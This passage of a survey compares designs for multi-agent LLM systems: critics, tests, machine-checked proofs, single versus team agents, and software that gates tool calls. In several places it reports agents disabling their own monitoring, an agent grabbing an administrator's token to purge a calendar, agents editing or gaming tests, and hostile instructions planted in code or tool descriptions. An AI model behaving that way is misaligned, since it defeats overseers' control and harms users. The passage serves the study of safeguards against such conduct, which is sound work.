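*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to software repair. A planner lists the steps, a coder writes a patch and a tester writes tests for it. The patch and the tests then run in a sandbox, a sealed environment with limited memory and no network access. If anything fails, a debugger reads the error output and revises the code, up to three times. A critic then reads the task, the code and the execution results, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

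The evaluation used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as a solution if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. With GPT-4o in every role, AgentForge solved 40%, compared with 14% for a single GPT-4o call without tools, which is a weak baseline. A GPT-4o agent that could run tests in a loop of up to ten steps solved only 12%, so either being able to run tests is not enough or the agent was badly set up.

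AgentForge cost about 14 cents per task and the single call about 5 cents. Because AgentForge solved more tasks, the cost per solved task was about the same, at 36 and 39 cents.

Kumar and colleagues then removed one agent at a time and repeated the test on 100 of the tasks:

| Agent removed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Critic | 38 |
| Debugger | 31 |
| Tester | 28 |
| Planner | 19 |

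They conclude that the gain comes mainly from execution feedback. The tester does matter much more than the critic, but the planner matters more than either.

The critic may have contributed nothing. Even if those four tasks were the only ones whose outcome changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). In the published algorithm, the critic's final verdict can only withhold a patch, so it can't increase the number of tasks solved. A real gain would have to come from earlier verdicts that the coder reads in later steps.

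The same algorithm does not fully enforce the paper's principle that every change must survive execution. Code that still fails after three repairs goes to the critic, which can approve it. In a stricter design, the sandbox would reject failing patches and send the critic only those that pass.

Kumar and colleagues also examined 30 AgentForge failures. In 12, the system had worked on the wrong file or line, and in six the debugger kept making similar failing changes. Eight patches were wrong or incomplete, and in about a third of those cases the tester's tests were at fault. These tests covered only the failure already observed, or relied on details such as function names that the patch had changed.

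### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is the strictest kind of automatic critic. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the author, so an unreliable model can write the proof.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. Dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. The agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

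A proof can pass Lean without establishing the intended theorem. Its author could add a convenient axiom, leave a gap marked by a placeholder, or prove a different statement under the theorem's name. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

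Proof checking didn't solve coordination. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which smaller statements each theorem depends on, so that they can see what remains to be proved. Once Lean had accepted a theorem, any agent could build on it without rereading its proof, which is safer than relying on most other kinds of shared state.

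*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and a grader checked every proof submitted to the shared repository. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But the team had a head start because it received 60 statements to prove, along with definitions and 47 proved lemmas from the September project.

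The same method works for programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs, produced jointly with the company Theorem, for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

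A fuzz test tries some inputs, while a proof covers all inputs within its stated limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of Claude's proofs: 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but its answers may still be wrong. The faulty date parser could satisfy such a proof, because reading 3 April as 4 March doesn't crash anything.

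### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to automatic checks is that they repeat the misunderstandings of whoever wrote them. Suppose the executor wrongly believed the project put the month first in dates, and wrote a test requiring 03/04/2026 to give 4 March. The wrong code would pass, and the test would make it look more trustworthy.

AgentForge's tester works from the code and the planner's description of the step, so if both contain the same misreading of the bug report, the tests will probably repeat it. In VERIMAP, the planner writes the checks instead of the executor, but it also writes the executor's instructions, so one mistake can enter both. BOBA-Bench examines how far agents' own tests can be trusted. Even a sound test can fail to protect the user if an agent cheats, for example by writing code that recognises the test's inputs.

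Formal proofs have the same weakness. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, argues that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 express a software kit in formal languages, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't establish that the rest of the code was correct. Tolmach and Klaus write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume.

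Some properties are difficult even to state. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. He also warns that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many things.

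SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly, shows how much the label "formally verified" can leave out. In October 2025 its developer announced a project to verify all its core components in Lean. Gunton found that the work established strong security properties for certain parts, but also described known limitations and further gaps discovered later.

Advocates of automatic checks can reply that a critic that reads has the same problem in a less visible form, because it also judges the work by its own understanding of the request. A written check makes that understanding explicit, so a person can correct it once and software can apply it to every later version. The specification is also often much shorter than the work. To learn what the Fermat proof establishes, a person can read a one-line statement and the definitions behind it, and let Lean check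 the 13 million lines.

The best protection is a specification from outside the team. Anthropic compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and based its library proofs on tests that already existed. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. The check for the date parser should likewise come from the project's bug report instead of the executor's code.

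Many requests have no such source. It is hard to write a program that tests whether a summary is fair or a chart is clear, and VERIMAP also relies on a model's judgement for such work. Even where code can check the work, a critic can be useful if it reads the checks before the executor starts, when a missing rule about day-first dates takes one line to add.

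## The case for keeping the work in one agent

A third view is that dividing the work among agents causes many of the errors that critics and automatic checks later look for, and more errors than critics remove. A single agent that plans and executes in one context has read the whole request and can see its own earlier choices.

### Actions carry implicit decisions

The best-known version of this argument comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives developers two principles: agents should share their full histories instead of just messages, and "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes code makes many choices about style, structure and unusual cases that its instructions don't cover. A second agent that can't see those choices will make its own, which may conflict with the first agent's.

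Yan imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misreads its instructions and draws a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that doesn't match. Giving both agents the original request might prevent the misreading, but the bird and background could still differ in style because neither agent sees what the other is doing. According to *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), duplicated code and mismatched programming interfaces can arise in the same way.

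In ordinary software the conflict can be harder to spot. Suppose a planner divides a calendar feature between two executors, and the request doesn't mention time zones:

- Executor A writes the function that saves appointments. It converts each time to UTC, the international standard time.
- Executor B writes the function that loads them. It assumes the file contains local times.

A user in London enters an appointment for 14:00 on 3 July. London is an hour ahead of UTC in summer, so the file contains 13:00, which the calendar then displays. Each executor's tests pass because they check its function against its own assumption. Even a test that saves and loads an appointment would pass in January, when London time is the same as UTC. A critic that reviews the functions separately would find nothing wrong with either.

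A single agent would probably avoid the mistake, because it would have the saving function in its context when it wrote the loading function. The planner could also prevent the mistake by telling both executors to store times in UTC, but only if it foresaw the problem.

Potential conflicts grow faster than the team, since n executors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict in a project would be 5% with two executors, 26% with four and 76% with eight.

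Errors can also arise when one agent hands work to the next. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs. A single agent can still lose information on long tasks, when its history no longer fits in its context. Yan suggests using another model to compress the history into key decisions, but warns that this is hard to get right. For example, if the summary omitted the choice of UTC, the calendar bug would return.

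### Cognition's revised position

Cognition has since changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes several arrangements the company now uses. In most of them, one agent writes while others advise it. He still considers unstructured swarms of agents mostly a distraction.

Devin Review, one of the advisers, finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coder beforehand, which seems to contradict the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan explains that the coder's context fills up over hours of work, and models make worse decisions as their context grows. A reviewer that starts without that context also has to work out what the code does, so it may question something the coder assumed.

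The reviewer doesn't know everything the user asked for, so Devin filters the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions. Devin, which wrote the code, therefore makes the final decision, which a veto would have given to the critic. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, and Cognition sells Devin.

For larger jobs, a manager Devin divides the work among child Devins and combines their results, which is closer to the design Yan rejected in 2025. Cognition had to correct several problems to make this work. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and agents wrote to their children as if they shared the same context. Agents also didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed.

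### What goes wrong in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Human experts developed a list of failure types, called MAST, from 150 of the records. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then helped to apply the list to a larger collection of 1,642 records. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups:

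| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
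| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Missing or incomplete verification accounts for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%, or 17.3% together.

These figures support the single-agent view less than they might seem to. A lone agent can also disobey a task, repeat steps or stop too early, and the percentages don't show how often one would. Withholding information and ignoring another agent, the two modes most clearly caused by dividing the work, make up only 2.7% of failures. The true share may be higher, because an executor that was never given the day-first rule would count as disobeying the task.

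Cemri and colleagues also used models that are now out of date, from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models and finds that incorrect verification separates failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 83% and 43% with Kimi K2. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has often just checked it and missed the error.

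Other work gives clearer examples of how a handover can go wrong. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) counts 109 failures in which models that had to coordinate on puzzles moved without confirming the layout. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds a failure that is not in MAST, in which agents that keep their information private may never discover that a colleague has the ability they need.

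### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the control group that MAST lacks, a single agent. It compares that agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, system and task set. All systems had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so a team had to share its budget among its members. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

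The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

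Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third assesses operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to three separate agents, but only the crafting agent was necessary. Across all the tasks and teams, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%.

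Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves about 45% of a task set. The evidence for this threshold is mixed. The statistical effect weakened when they allowed for similarities among results from the same task set, and one team of agents outperformed the single agent on office tasks even though the single agent already solved 63% of them. The losses on software repair were small, and each combination was tested on only 20 repairs.

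The study measured errors in two ways. The trace-level figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the agents' records. The relative failure rate divides each team's share of failed tasks by the single agent's:

| Structure | Tasks solved | Relative failure rate | Trace-level error growth | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, no discussion | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
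| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Lead agent with helpers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Lead agent, helpers also talk | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Separate agents failed about 18% more often than the single agent, although the 17.2 could be misread as meaning they got 17 times as many tasks wrong. The other teams failed about as often as the single agent. The paper puts the ratio slightly higher, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Separate agents did worst because the system joined their outputs without comparing them, so checking seems to help a team. But the teams that checked their work needed about four to six times as many turns to match one agent.

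Larger teams also use more tokens (the units of text that models process). On app-building tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), total token use kept rising as the team grew, although use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also produce working software and still neglect something that no member was assigned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

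It can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives an average of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, does not reliably predict what a team will do.

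Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams ran the complete program less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to repair it when they saw that it missed sick patients. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4 on the sepsis task, but only from 12 to 10 on the recommender. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them, so the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

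They tried several remedies. These are the average gains in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Add a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Appoint a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Add both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is evidence against relying on critics to fix problems caused by dividing the work. The lead's success on the sepsis task partly supports the single-agent view, because the role lets one agent see the whole program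 and fix it.

### Agents that serve different people

Division causes further trouble when agents have different users. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something scarce. They compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, with teams in which each person had an agent. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

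| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code awaiting release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

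As the group sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Messaging didn't always help. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without a messaging tool, at 81% against 69.5% on comparable runs, although they could still read shared patient notes. In the fourth setting, the request was delivered to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. Agents often ordered before reading their messages.

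Specific fixes improved the teams' results. Claude teams in groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. Stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 71% to 95%, though the same instructions might have improved the coordinator too. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 46% succeeded on a plain rerun and 73% succeeded when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. These teams served people with different goals, so their failures only partly apply to a planner and executor working for one user.

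### Where several agents still have the advantage

Giving each agent the full context only partly solves this problem. Cognition does this when a coding agent consults a stronger model, which gets a copy of everything the first has read. But each additional agent that reads the full context adds to the cost, and irrelevant detail can impair its judgement, which is partly why the Isotopes system filters messages. The full context also can't include decisions that another agent hasn't made yet, so the two calendar executors could start with identical histories and still choose different time zones.

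Another reply is that parallel work saves time. Kim and colleagues compared the success rates of teams and single agents with equal computing budgets, which doesn't measure any time a team saves. The 999 helpers in Anthropic's second Fermat project could work in parallel because each theorem had an exact statement, so hidden choices inside a proof couldn't conflict. Yan notes that the most impressive demonstrations with many agents, such as building a compiler, also have a simple test of success that most software lacks.

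The best argument for a second agent is that a fresh reader may see what the author missed. The critic is the easiest role to give to a separate agent, because a reviewer that only reads and comments doesn't add conflicting decisions to the code.

Teams of agents suit research across separate sources, and projects whose parts have fixed interfaces that software can check. A single agent suits work in which each step depends on the last or many small choices must be consistent, especially if one agent already does that work well. The date parser is a job for one agent. A second agent could usefully review the patch without seeing the first agent's history, but it would need the bug report.

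## The case for enforcing tool rules outside the agents

Critics, tests and a shared context can help a system produce the right work, but they can't recall an email an agent has sent or undo a payment it has made. Advocates of the fourth view argue that no agent, critics included, should be the last barrier before a tool runs. Agents decide by reading text, which may be ambiguous or hostile, so they want ordinary software to decide by fixed rules whether each tool call runs.

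Agents can easily misread or ignore rules that exist only as text. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In an internal Microsoft test with written instructions as the only safeguard, 12 of 45 attacks (26.67%) succeeded.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with an enforced gate for four coding agents. Agents rarely overstepped, doing so in 4 of 60 runs with no gate and a neutral instructions file. Behind the gate, they requested a forbidden operation in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these, an agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused all seven attempts.

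### One call through an enforcement point

The enforcement point is the software outside the agents that allows or refuses each tool call. Suppose the executor in the date-parser example wants to save its patch. The following steps combine the algorithm of Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, with the identity checks that Amazon's cloud division recommends in AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*:

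1. The harness sends the call to the enforcement point instead of the tool.
2. The enforcement point establishes which agent is calling and which user it is working for, using credentials that the model can't edit.
3. It reads the tool's name and arguments.
4. It looks up the rules that apply, along with running totals such as the number of calls in the past minute.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. Sigdel and Baral's version can also alter a call, for example by cleaning up an argument.
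6. It logs the decision and the reason. If the call runs, it removes any secrets from the output and logs the result. If not, it tells the agent why and suggests a fix.

The user's identity matters because an agent often has wider access than the person it is working for. AWS warns that if the system drops that identity, every call runs with the agent's permissions. A receptionist could then use a hospital's assistant to change an appointment that only a doctor may change. AWS's example of a better rule lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients.

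### A policy for the date parser

An agent-to-tool policy states which agent may call which tool, with which arguments and under which conditions. Here is a small one for the date parser, in which `/repo` is the workspace:

```yaml
default: refuse
priority: [refuse, ask, allow]
rules:
  - id: 1
    agents: [planner, executor, critic]
    tools: [read_file]
    path: /repo/**
    decision: allow
  - id: 2
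    agents: [executor]
    tools: [write_file]
    path: /repo/**
    decision: allow
  - id: 3
    agents: [executor]
    tools: [write_file, delete_file]
    path: /repo/tests/**
    decision: refuse
  - id: 4
    agents: [executor, critic]
    tools: [run_tests]
    decision: allow
  - id: 5
    agents: [executor]
    tools: [delete_file]
    path: /repo/**
    decision: ask
```

Under the principle of least privilege, each role gets only the access its job requires. The planner can read, the executor can also write in the workspace, and the critic can read and run tests.

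First, the executor asks to write to `/repo/dates/parse.py`. Rule 2 matches and no other rule does, so the call goes ahead.

Later, the executor tries to make the failing test pass by editing the test. It asks to write to `/repo/dates/../tests/test_parse.py`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the real destination is the test folder. Rules 2 and 3 both match, and a refusal takes priority over a permission. The log entry reads:

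```json
{"user": "maria", "agent": "executor", "tool": "write_file",
 "path": "/repo/tests/test_parse.py", "rule": 3,
 "decision": "refuse", "reason": "Test files are read-only"}
```

The enforcement point has to resolve the real path before it looks up the rules. If it compared only the start of the path as written, the file would appear to be in the `dates` folder and it would allow the call.

The default refusal covers tools that the policy doesn't mention. If a comment in the parser file tells the executor to upload the project's passwords, the executor may try, but no rule allows an upload. Rule 4 is a weak point because running the tests also runs whatever code the executor has written, and that code could upload the passwords. The tests should therefore run in a sandbox with no network and no write access to the real repository.

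The policy would allow the executor's faulty first patch, since it only writes to a file the executor may change. Enforcement limits the damage an agent can do, but the system still needs a critic or a test to find mistakes.

### Commercial designs

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds the policy check that MCP lacks. The toolkit intervenes at three stages:

- **Before an agent sees a tool,** it scans the tool's description for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of trusted tools.
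- **Before each call,** it applies rules in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, or in Rego or Cedar, which are languages for writing access rules.
- **After each call,** it inspects the response for malicious instructions and leaked data.

Each log entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. As of April 2026, the toolkit checked calls one at a time and couldn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

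AWS gives similar advice, built around its own products. Its gateway blocks any call that no Cedar rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Developers can first run a policy in a log-only mode, which records the calls it would have blocked. For database writes, outgoing emails and payments, AWS recommends pausing the workflow until a person approves, and sending the request to someone else if nobody answers in time.

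AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* ranks organisations on a five-level scale. At the first level, an agent can access every available tool and decides for itself which to call. A gateway that refuses calls by default appears only at the fourth level.

### What enforcement costs

Fixed rules are very quick to evaluate. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules once, in advance, so later decisions need no model. *ToolFence* (2026) compares each call with an expected pattern and uses a model only for calls that don't match. Its tests also include CaMeL, an earlier defence that keeps untrusted data away from the agent's plan by running the plan in a special interpreter.

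| Design | Measured time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | Under 1 ms per call | Microsoft |
| *NOMOS* | 0.003 ms per decision | Its developers |
| *ToolFence* | 10.3 s per task (6.3 s with no defence) | Its developers |
| CaMeL | 81.7 s per task (6.3 s with no defence) | ToolFence's developers |

In the NOMOS tests, which simulated an airline's customer service, using a model to check every state-changing call took 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. Task success didn't differ significantly between the model and the fixed gate.

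Refusals can slow agents down, and may also stop them from finishing their work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard whose policy is written in Lean. Without the guard, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was in place. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). When the guard refused calls without giving feedback, success fell to 68.9% (p = 0.007), so it is worth telling an agent why a call failed.

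Sigdel and Baral found a much larger cost. They replayed recorded tool calls in a simulation with no language model, and inserted unsafe calls and tool failures. Each row of the table adds rules to the one above:

| Policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0% | 16 of 45 |
| Check the types of arguments | 0% | 16 of 45 |
| Restrict which tools can run | 0% | 16 of 45 |
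| Limit arguments and budgets | 60% | 6 of 45 |
| Require approvals and redact output | 68% | 3 of 45 |

A list of permitted tools blocked none of the unsafe calls. The dangerous call in the date-parser policy also uses a tool the executor needs, and only its path distinguishes it from a safe call. The loss of completed tasks is probably larger than it would be with real agents, because a recorded sequence can't try a safer route after a refusal.

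Pattern-matching rules can also be too broad. The simulation's detector for passwords and keys found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of the strings it flagged was a secret.

### When a tool does more than its description

Rules about tool names and arguments rely on each tool doing only what its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file` that saves a file but also sends the size of its contents to an outside metrics service. The enforcement point would allow the call because the tool and path are both permitted.

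A prototype developed at Brown University infers from a tool's code what the tool can do. It traces every route through the code and lists the effects, such as writing a file or using the network. In one example, the list shows that the path and the content given to a tool can both affect what it writes to disk, and that the content can also affect what it sends over the network.

The network entry shows the hidden transmission, so a policy that bans network use around sensitive code can block the tool. But the path the tool will write to is known only when the call arrives, so relying on the analysis alone would mean rejecting every tool that can write to arbitrary paths.

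In the prototype, the tool's developer therefore puts a small sandbox around each such operation. The user's software sends rules for that sandbox with every call, such as one that allows writes only in the workspace. The analysis confirms that the tool uses the sandbox and can't alter the rules.

Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. Only the combination of code analysis and sandboxes blocked all three harmful versions and allowed all three harmless ones. But the prototype assumes that a suitable policy is already available for each request, and handles only tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. Developers would also have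 to modify their tools, and the user would need proof that the server was running the analysed code.

### What a critic should be allowed to do

A critic with tools can gather its own evidence. In the date-parser example, a critic that can run code can test 03/04/2026 itself instead of trusting the executor's log. But the critic also reads the executor's code and messages, which may contain hostile instructions. If the critic can send email or read passwords, an attacker could use those instructions as another way to do both. The policy above gives the critic no such access.

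Another option is to give the critic no tools. In *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs that make robot arms do jobs such as placing a bowl on a plate. A planner lists the steps, a coder writes the code for each one, and a verifier judges the result. An auditor, which is also a language model, reads the code, the printed output, the verifier's verdict and two camera images. It then proposes keeping the step, retrying it, making a new plan or giving up.

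The auditor can't call tools or reach the robot, and it must reply in a fixed format. A controller with six fixed rules makes the decision. It keeps a step only if the code ran properly, the verifier passed the step and the auditor proposed keeping it. Even if hostile text completely misleads the auditor, the controller won't keep a step that the verifier failed.

In 300 simulated trials, the auditor opposed keeping 135 of the 3,400 steps that the verifier had passed. It never proposed keeping a step that the verifier hadn't passed. The controller changed only 62 of 4,440 proposals, all because the system had no plans left to try. The rule against keeping unverified steps was therefore a guarantee that the controller never had to enforce.

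RegHarness solved 158 of 180 trials, compared with 71 for the team of agents it was based on. Most of the gain came from improved robot skills. With those skills, the original team solved 135, so the auditor, the controller and the other run-time changes added 23. The auditor accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of the model calls.

An auditor without tools can still influence what the robot does. This auditor rewrote 67% of the plans and 49% of the code drafts before they ran, so any mistake or hostile instruction it picked up could reach the robot through the code. Liu and colleagues traced two failures to its rewrites, with low confidence. An auditor that could only accept or reject would have less of this influence.

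For software, the harness can run the tests and give the critic the results, as AgentForge does. The critic then has evidence that the executor didn't write, and needs no tools, but the critic can't try a new input, such as 03/04/2026 in the date-parser example.

### Letting a model judge unusual calls

Critics of fixed rules reply that nobody can foresee every legitimate or harmful action. A tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything, and LEANGUARD lists such commands among those whose effects it can't determine. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based system, warns that a rule can always give the same answer and still be wrong or incomplete. On this view, software should decide routine calls and a model should judge the rest.

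Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in auto mode, as the company describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project, which the user can reverse. A separate model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt, and reasons at length only about the calls it initially blocks.

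This judge is also a critic without tools. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. When the planner hands work to another agent, the planner's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so anything the planner requests looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judge check the instruction before the handover.

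Anthropic's original tests gave these error rates:

| | False rejection rate, 10,000 real calls | False acceptance rate, 52 real overeager actions | False acceptance rate, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 real cases, the actual share of harmful actions it lets through could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

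The usual alternative is to ask a person to approve each risky call, but people do this badly when requests are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had a research vendor insert one dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests stopped only about 5%.

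The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result is a reason to ask people rarely, and about decisions they will take time over. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When nobody has stated the limits

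An outside test of auto mode gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 jobs such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. The requests left some limits unstated. For example, a user asked the agent to remove old files without saying that it should remove only that user's own.

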